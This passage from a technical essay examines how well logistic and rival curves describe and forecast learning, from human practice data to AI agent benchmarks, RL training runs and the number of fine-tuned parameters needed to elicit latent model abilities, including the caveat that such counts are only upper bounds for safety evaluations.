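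The strongest replies concerned forgetting. Defenders of the power function agreed that averaging could mislead but found that it had not misled them. They reached the same conclusions with arithmetic and geometric averages, and power functions also fitted individual people much better than exponentials did. In later research on memory from one minute to 28 days after study, an exponential fitted individuals best, but a Bayesian comparison that accounted for each curve's ability to imitate the others favored a power function. The averaging artefact is real, but one has to check whether it explains a particular data set.

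In research on practice, the dispute between the power function and the exponential eventually moved to a third curve. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that both functions assume improvement slows steadily from the start, which is clearly untrue of some learners. It added a delayed exponential, which allows for a slow start, and used methods that accounted for differences in the curves' flexibility. The delayed exponential did best in a clear majority of the paper's experimental paradigms.

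Researchers spent decades comparing two curves that shared a mistaken assumption about many learners. A similar addition to the curves compared here would be one that stays at zero until the number of trained parameters, N, reaches some minimum.

### EdgeBench

*EdgeBench*, published in July 2026, measures how AI agents improve as they work on a task and receive feedback. Its logistic fit is among the most impressive in recent AI research, but it is also a fit to averages, and its horizontal axis is time spent on the task, not the number of trained parameters.

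ByteDance Seed gave five models three 12-hour runs on each of 134 tasks, including software engineering, scientific problems and theorem proving. The score is the best so far, so it cannot fall. The average score over all tasks rose from 39.0 points after two hours to 51.3 after twelve for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 23.3 to 31.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A logistic in log time with a fitted ceiling had an R² of at least 0.997 for every model. For longer runs, of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks, R² was at least 0.993.

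Those figures don't settle which curve is true, because almost any sensible formula gets a high R² on a smooth curve that only rises. *EdgeBench* lists average scores every two hours from two to twelve. Fitting a straight line in log time to those six scores gives an R² between 0.97 and 0.999 across the five models. The highest is for GLM-5.1, whose scores barely curve on this axis. Each model had reached 69% to 76% of its 12-hour score by two hours, so these scores cover only the upper part of any S-shaped curve.

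Comparing the logistic with the other curves is more informative. The next table lists the published errors and a calculation of how many independent data points the logistic would need for an AIC lead of 10.

| Curve in time | Typical error, in points | Points needed for a logistic lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic in log time | 0.390 | – |
| Log-normal | 0.398 | about 250 |
| Gompertz | 0.402 | about 170 |
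| Stretched exponential | 0.404 | about 140 |
| Straight line in log time | 0.717 | about 10 |

Frequent measurements would supply hundreds of points, but they would not be independent, because the best score after ten hours includes everything achieved in the first nine. There is therefore strong evidence against the straight line but only weak evidence against the other S-curves, as ByteDance Seed acknowledge.

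The logistic fit also improves steadily as *EdgeBench* averages over more tasks, from one to all 134. Individual tasks show long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and smooth gains, and only the average is close to a logistic. ByteDance Seed call the law a property of the population of tasks. The ten-task example shows why a better fit doesn't reveal what individual tasks do. If the positions of the jumps followed a log-logistic distribution, averaging more tasks would bring the curve closer to a logistic, even though each task's curve was still a step.

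#### The derivation and its conditions

ByteDance Seed's theory, outlined earlier, predicts a logistic curve for a single task made up of many small, well-connected scoring units. The curve for a task with only a few large units would still look jagged, because each success would change the score a lot.

Going from one task to the benchmark requires two further conditions, which averaging doesn't guarantee. The tasks' midpoints must be close together in log time, and their curves must be similarly steep. ByteDance Seed explain that if the midpoints are widely spread, the average may still be a smooth S-curve but not necessarily a logistic, and its fitted midpoint and slope will depend on the time window. A good fit to the average doesn't confirm either condition, so testing the theory also requires checking the midpoints and steepness of the individual tasks' curves.

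ByteDance Seed present the theory as one sufficient explanation for the curve. They list other ways it could fail, such as bottlenecks between groups of units or a ceiling that moves as the agent discovers new approaches.

#### Forecasting the later hours

Predicting new data is a harder test of a curve than fitting existing data. ByteDance Seed fitted the logistic to the first 6.5 hours of each 12-hour run and predicted the rest. The typical error was below 1 point for all five models. GPT-5.4's results departed somewhat from the forecast, possibly because its service had more interruptions after the sixth hour.

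From six hours to twelve, the averages rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points, so an error of almost 1 point would be a sizable share of the change. A straight line in log time through the scores at two, four and six hours predicts GLM-5.1's 12-hour score to within 0.2 points, but overshoots Opus 4.8's by 3.0. The forecasts therefore support leveling off for some models more than others. Forecasting the same hours with the log-normal and the stretched exponential would show whether the logistic has any advantage over them.

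#### What carries over to trained parameters

The method applies to PGR better than the result does. A researcher can fit PGR at small N, predict it at larger N, and check how the prediction error changes as more tasks are averaged. The S-curves should nearly tie here too, because their shapes are similar.

PGR may not change smoothly with the number of trained parameters, N, because it can fall as N rises. Plotting the best result from any run with up to N trained parameters would give a smoother curve that never falls, but it would hide real drops and favor lucky runs.

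The theoretical case against the stretched exponential does not apply to fits against the number of trained parameters. ByteDance Seed reject that curve partly because it suits repeated independent attempts, whereas their agents build on earlier work. Training runs with different numbers of trained parameters don't build on one another, so the same reasoning could favor the stretched exponential over the logistic.

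### A logistic that failed

Kadie (1995) gives a case where a logistic did badly on learning data. The work concerns classifiers of that period, and the horizontal axis is the number of training examples.

Kadie used C4.5, a program that learns decision trees and rules, on three sets of diagnostic cases: soybean diseases, heart disease and hearing problems. The first test measured how well each curve described accuracy across all the available examples. The second measured how well each curve, fitted using only 100 examples, predicted accuracy with nearly all of them (218 to 300, depending on the data set). Kadie repeated the second test 30 times on each data set. The table gives the ratio described earlier, where 1 is a perfect fit.

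| Data set | Logistic, describing | Rival, describing | Logistic, predicting | Rival, predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean | 0.826 | 0.974 | 0.230 | 0.982 |
| Heart | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.501 | 0.963 |
| Hearing | 0.893 | 0.955 | 0.454 | 0.925 |

All 90 of the logistic curve's predictions were too high. The curve had looked much better on the 100 examples used to fit it, with ratios of 0.937 to 0.970, so a good fit within the observed range gave little indication that the predictions would be too high.

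However, this logistic differs from the one in the elicitation studies. It uses the raw number of examples instead of the logarithm, and its ceiling is fixed at 100% accuracy. On the heart data, the rival curve's estimated ceiling was about 75%, so the logistic was bound to overshoot eventually. On the soybean data, the rival curve's estimated ceiling was almost 100%, so the fixed ceiling doesn't explain that result. The problem there was the logistic's shape. It approaches its ceiling exponentially fast as the raw count grows, but real accuracy with 300 examples was still only 84%.

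The rival model, which beat the other logistic by a wide margin, is also built on a logistic, and it is closer in form to the elicitation curve. Its core formula is z/(z + 1), where z increases linearly with the number of examples. This is exactly a logistic in log z with k = 1. Kadie added a fitted ceiling and an adjustment for how common each diagnosis was. Kadie's data did not establish this model as the best one, because a more complicated curve from learning theory predicted about equally well overall.

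### A useful curve need not be true

Arguably, none of this matters if the curve is only a summary. Newell and Rosenbloom's "more or less" allowed for some misfit, and a power law can describe a group's average practice times well even if no one in the group follows it. Kadie treats the choice between well-fitting models as a trade-off between ease of calculation and constants that measure something interesting. *EdgeBench* similarly presents its fitted constants as descriptions of the average curve.

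This is a good defense when the summary hardly depends on the choice of curve. In the six-point comparison, the four curves that level off gave N50 values between about 45 and 65, although they differed in almost every other way. A researcher could report that range, and use it to compare two models, without deciding which curve is true.

In the ten-task example, an N50 of 97 describes the average fairly well, but the individual tasks switch on at anywhere from 2 to 5,000 trained parameters. A reader deciding whether a particular ability can be elicited by training few parameters needs that range or, better, the N50 for that task.

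## What the fitted curve can predict

A fitted N50 can summarize an average even if the curve is wrong, but most people want more than a summary. Some want to predict scores at untested values of N. Others want to know whether training elicited an ability or taught it, or how capability grows with scale in general. The evidence is strongest for prediction, though most of it comes from experiments that varied training time rather than the number of trained parameters.

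### Predicting scores at untested sizes

Predicting a score between two tested sizes is fairly safe. In the worked comparison on the 3B model, N = 126 is halfway on the log axis between the tested sizes of 63 and 252. The four curves that level off predict PGRs between 64% and 72% there, so the choice of curve matters less than the noise in a single score.

Predicting beyond the tested range is much riskier. In the earlier example, three curves through the same two points predicted 99% recovery at anywhere from 39,000 to 250,000 parameters. A held-out test measures this risk by fitting each candidate curve to the scores at smaller values of N, predicting the scores at larger ones and comparing the errors. Leaving out a value from the middle of the range doesn't test extrapolation, because the curve only has to join the points on either side.

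The table below shows the test results for the 3B model. Each curve is fitted to the four smallest adapters, which have 16 to 504 trained parameters, and then used to predict PGR for the two largest. The typical error is the root mean square of the two prediction errors, in percentage points.

| Prediction | N = 8,064 | N = 129,024 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured PGR | 82% | 93% | – |
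| Same PGR as at N = 504 | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| Saturating exponential, fitted ceiling | 85% | 85% | 6 |
| Power-law approach to 1 | 94% | 98% | 10 |
| Logistic, ceiling 1 | 99% | 100% | 13 |
| Stretched exponential, ceiling 1 | 100% | 100% | 14 |
| Logistic, fitted ceiling | 117% | 124% | 33 |
| Straight line in log N | 139% | 189% | 79 |

The best curve does no better than assuming that performance stays constant after N = 504. A held-out test should always include a simple baseline like this one, because even a poor model can have a small error if the scores hardly change. Two noisy points are too few to rank the curves whose errors range from 6 to 14, and the largest adapters may have had redundant parameters. But the test does show that the straight line predicts poorly, even though it fit the first four points reasonably well.

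When the logistic's ceiling is fitted too, the first four points are not enough to determine it well. Fitting them gives a ceiling of about 125%, but values from 110% to 150% fit nearly as well. Fitting all six points gives 90%.

### Why the ceiling is hard to see early

With a fitted ceiling A, the logistic becomes

PGR = A × N^k / (N^k + M^k)

where M is the N at which PGR reaches half the ceiling. When N is far below M, this is approximately A(N/M)^k. The data then determine only the combination A/M^k, and a higher ceiling with a later midpoint fits just as well. The next table shows two such curves, both with k = 1.

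| N | A = 100%, M = 1,000 | A = 50%, M = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 | 99.0% | 49.8% |

The ceiling can be estimated only once the curve has started to flatten. With data only up to N = 100, a researcher could not tell these two curves apart with any realistic number of seeds, even though one levels off at twice the height of the other.

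The same problem occurs in studies of reinforcement learning that fit scores against training time. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fitted logistic curves to the scores of a 14B Qwen3 model. In the run trained only on math, the score on the LiveCodeBench programming test rose from 29% to 35%. The fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed, and the midpoint was more than a million GPU-hours away. In a second run, trained on math and code, the fitted ceiling for the same test was 48.5% when scores were fitted against GPU-hours and 38.0% when they were fitted against training steps.

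Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, concluded that the ceiling can't be identified reliably unless a run is long enough for performance to level off. Most of their runs were too short, so they fitted a straight line in log compute instead and treated it as a local approximation.

A curve that is reasonable for describing a run can still fail as a forecast. The logistic and straight-line fits in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 training steps. The study then continued both runs, one on math only and one on math and code, to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the extra steps, the math-only run stayed closer to the straight line. The run on math and code flattened, so the logistic predicted its average score better, while the straight line overshot by more and more.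 Forecasts for math tests were more reliable than those for coding and planning. Neither curve was the better forecast in general, and the early scores did not indicate which one would be better for a given run.

### The 100,000 GPU-hour forecast

In the best-known successful forecast, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8B model on math problems with reinforcement learning and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted a logistic in log compute to the scores up to 50,000 GPU-hours, extended the curve to 100,000, and continued the run. The later scores followed the curve closely. The scores of a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, also closely followed a curve fitted to its first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended to 45,000.

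This is good evidence that a well-behaved run can be forecast, but the 8B forecast was fairly easy because the model had already made most of its gain. Its fitted curve has a ceiling of 64.5%, a midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.70. On that curve, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The predicted rise was therefore at most about 3 percentage points, which assumes a starting pass rate of zero. Khatri and colleagues give 2 points as a reasonable margin of error for the ceiling, based on three repeated runs of a smaller setup. For Scout, the same calculation gives a rise of at most 6 points.

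The forecasts therefore mainly tested whether the runs would stay stable and their curves would flatten where expected. Stability was not guaranteed, since one GRPO-based recipe in the comparison broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

The fitting procedure also helped, because Khatri and colleagues considered only ceilings between 45% and 80%. Their estimate is well inside that range, so the limits probably didn't determine it, but they would have hidden a ceiling estimate as high as the 125% in the 3B example.

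Other work shows how much the results depend on which runs and scores go into the fit. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted a logistic to the cumulative solve rate of a model trained by self-play, on problems it generated itself. Removing the last 30% of the data lowered the fitted ceiling by only 1.6%. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fitted the curve to the first 71% of each run, on average, and checked it on the rest. Where a run was too unstable for a logistic, it used the best observed score as the ceiling, so forecast errors calculated this way describe only the runs that a logistic suited.

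### What a held-out test on N would need

Forecasting in N is harder than forecasting in compute because each value of N needs its own training run and learning-rate sweep, which leaves far fewer points to fit and less reason for neighboring scores to agree. A single reinforcement learning run produces a long series of scores (about 75 for the 8B model's fit), and each checkpoint builds on the one before. Forecasting in N is easier in another respect, because N has a maximum. A researcher can fully fine-tune the model and measure where the curve should finish, whereas no one can train for an infinite number of GPU-hours.

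A useful test would fit each curve only to values of N up to about N50, leaving about half the rise to be predicted. The fixed ceiling would partly determine those predictions, and the test would show whether each curve has the right shape on the way up to it. Holding out the smallest values of N instead would test the predictions that matter most to someone asking how little training is enough.

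Testing one model on one task will rarely distinguish the logistic from the stretched exponential, so the researcher should repeat the test on many tasks and count how often each curve has the smaller error. If the two curves were equally good and the tasks independent, there would be only about a 2% chance that either curve would have the smaller error on at least nine of ten tasks.

### Measuring how much a model learned

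*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggests that the number of trained parameters offers "a potential route to distinguish elicitation from teaching". To check that idea, one needs a separate measure of how much a model learned. Donoway and colleagues propose *excess description length*, or EDL, which counts the bits of useful information that a model absorbs from its training data. The calculation has four steps:

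1. Before the model trains on each example, record the probability p that it gives to the correct answer, and convert this to bits as −log₂ p. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a probability of 1/64 costs 6.
2. Add up these costs over the first pass through the training data.
3. After training has finished, measure the average cost per answer on new examples, and multiply it by the number of training examples.
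4. Subtract the second total from the first.

Suppose two models each train on eight examples. For both, the loss starts at 6 bits per answer and finishes at 1 bit on new examples.

| Training example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited ability | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Taught ability | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 38 |

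The final model would need 8 bits for eight new answers, so EDL is 14 − 8 = 6 bits for the elicited ability and 38 − 8 = 30 bits for the taught one. The two models match in performance both before and after training, but EDL is lower for the first because it needed only a couple of examples to identify the task.

How EDL changes with the amount of data is also informative. Suppose training had stopped earlier, and the loss on new examples at that point equaled the loss on the next training example.

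| Training stops after | EDL per example, elicited | EDL per example, taught |
|---|---|---|
| 2 examples | 3.0 bits | 0 bits |
| 4 examples | 1.5 bits | 1.0 bits |
| 8 examples | 0.75 bits | 3.75 bits |

Average EDL falls with more examples when training elicits an ability, because each further example adds nothing new, but it rises at first when training teaches an ability, as the model learns to combine the parts. Donoway and colleagues report both patterns, measured per token, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks in Llama 3 models from 1B to 8B and Qwen2.5 models from 1.5B to 14B. When they shuffled the answers, EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should when there is nothing general to learn.

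*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance when the ability is latent. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. In controlled experiments, having or lacking relevant knowledge beforehand caused the difference between the patterns.

EDL also has limits. It depends on the training procedure, since a different learning rate can change both totals. Donoway and colleagues define it only for supervised fine-tuning, so it does not yet apply to adapters trained by reinforcement learning. It measures how well a model predicts answers, which does not always match how many it gets right.

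### Bits per trained parameter

Dividing EDL by N gives the number of bits absorbed per trained parameter. Donoway and colleagues found that small adapters start to fall behind full fine-tuning when this number passes a threshold, which is 1 bit or more for teaching but only about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation. The teaching threshold is of the same order as the 2 or so bits of factual knowledge per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) measured for whole models in *Physics of Language Models*.

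The threshold is lower for elicitation, possibly because most settings of a small adapter do nothing useful. Donoway and colleagues leave the theoretical basis of the thresholds open.

The thresholds make it hard to identify elicitation from N alone, because an elicited ability can need more parameters than a taught one even when it takes less information. The number of parameters needed to match full fine-tuning is roughly the information to be absorbed divided by the information each parameter can usefully hold. In the example above, the elicited ability would need 6 bits at 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter, or 60 to 600 parameters. The taught ability would need 30 bits at 1 bit per parameter, or about 30 parameters.

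Those numbers are invented, and real teaching tasks usually involve far more than 30 bits. The 1,000 arbitrary facts in the earlier example, at 13.3 bits each, would take around 13,000 parameters at the same threshold. But elicitation needs fewer parameters than teaching only if the information required falls by a larger factor than the information each parameter holds. If both fall by a factor of 100, the number of parameters stays the same. Researchers have to measure both factors for each task.

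### Whether a low N50 reveals a latent ability

A low N50 is suggestive but not conclusive, because N50 also depends on the training method, the adapter and the model family. In the GSM8K results described earlier, the same 7B model has an N50 below 13 with reinforcement learning and above 120 with supervised fine-tuning, although its latent ability is the same in both cases.

A low N50 can also occur when training teaches the model a small amount of new information. If a test contains many questions about one new 13-bit fact, a dozen or so parameters might be enough to store it. A high N50 does not prove that the model lacked an ability before training, since the training method may have been poor at eliciting it.

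Comparisons under fixed conditions are more informative. A researcher could keep the model, adapter, training method and learning-rate search the same, and measure N50 for the task and two controls. The first control would be an ability the model certainly has, such as arithmetic in an unfamiliar notation. The second would be a set of invented facts that the model can't have seen, chosen to take about as much information to learn. If the task's N50 is close to the first control's and far from the second's, the ability is probably latent. If the two controls have similar N50s, the method can't distinguish elicitation from teaching in that setting.

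Model size further complicates the interpretation. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on only 29 worked solutions written by DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. The 32B model recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5B and 7B models got better at predicting R1's text, as measured by loss on held-out solutions, but their problem-solving improved little or got worse. A measure based on prediction, like EDL, could mislead in such cases.

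A larger model also has more parameters to train, so the difference might have come from this extra capacity. The study tested this by training the 32B model with a rank-1 LoRA, which has 0.03% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning. Performance still improved substantially. According to the study, this suggests that general reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models.

That is a plausible reading of the 32B result, but the failures at 7B are weaker evidence that smaller models lack the ability. Training a small model to copy another model's solutions may be a poor way to elicit what it can do, as with the supervised runs of Morris and colleagues. Their reinforcement learning runs did improve a 7B model by training very few parameters, though on grade-school problems, which are easier than the tasks reasoning models are usually trained for.

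Sampling the untrained model gives a further check, if the number of samples is large enough. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compared a model's strategies before and after reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts per question each time. After training, 12.7% of the attempts used a strategy that had not appeared in the 16 earlier attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that training taught these strategies, because a strategy that the untrained model uses 1% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts about 85% of the time. It would almost certainly appear in 1,024 attempts.

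### Pretraining scaling laws describe something else

The best-known scaling laws concern pretraining. They relate a model's average loss on ordinary text to its total number of parameters, P, and the number of tokens it was trained on, D. A common form, used in the Chinchilla study, is

loss = E + F/P^f + G/D^g

where E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are fitted constants. Increasing P or D reduces one of the two power-law terms. Compute enters because it is roughly proportional to P times D.

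In an elicitation experiment, P and D are fixed because every adapter starts from the same pretrained model. The formula therefore gives one value for the whole curve and cannot predict how performance changes with N, so a logistic in N does not contradict it. Both use a bounded or shrinking quantity, and both can contain a power law, as the logistic does in its upper tail, but their exponents measure unrelated things.

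For the same reason, a logistic in N doesn't extend the pretraining laws. PGR also removes some of the information an extension would need. If full fine-tuning raises one model from 20% to 40% and another from 60% to 90%, both finish at a PGR of 100%. The curve shows how quickly each model approaches its own limit as N grows, but not how high that limit is or how it would change with a larger model.

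Researchers would have to vary pretraining and fine-tuning together to connect the two. Shen and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning compute. They pretrained chess-playing language models of up to a billion parameters on different amounts of data, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss predicted the puzzle score at a given amount of reinforcement learning, and the score rose faster during reinforcement learning in models pretrained on more data. A 1B language model trained on math text showed the same tendencies.

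The equivalent experiment for N would measure a full curve at each of several model sizes and amounts of pretraining, and fit N50, k and the raw ceiling as functions of P and D. Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models need fewer trained parameters, which is initial evidence about one of these relationships within one family of models.

### Measured counts are upper bounds

A measured parameter count is an upper bound on the minimum needed, because a better method might reach the same score with fewer. For example, if a run with 100 trained parameters succeeds and a run with 10 fails, the minimum is at most 100 but could still be 10 or fewer.

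In a safety evaluation, the fitted curve can support a warning that a dangerous ability is easy to elicit, but it can't show that the ability is hard to elicit, because it describes only one method. If a developer finds that eliciting the ability takes 10,000 trained parameters, someone with a better method might still need only 100.

The upper bounds hold for a fixed score but not for a fixed PGR, because a higher fully fine-tuned score lowers the PGR of every other run. A run that had recovered exactly half the gap with 100 parameters would then fall short of half, and would no longer show that 100 are enough. Better full fine-tuning can therefore raise N50, even though better methods for small adapters lower it.

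The other qualification is that only a measured success gives an upper bound. The N95 of about 2,700 in the worked comparison is not an upper bound, because it was read off a fitted curve and no adapter there recovered 95% of the gap.
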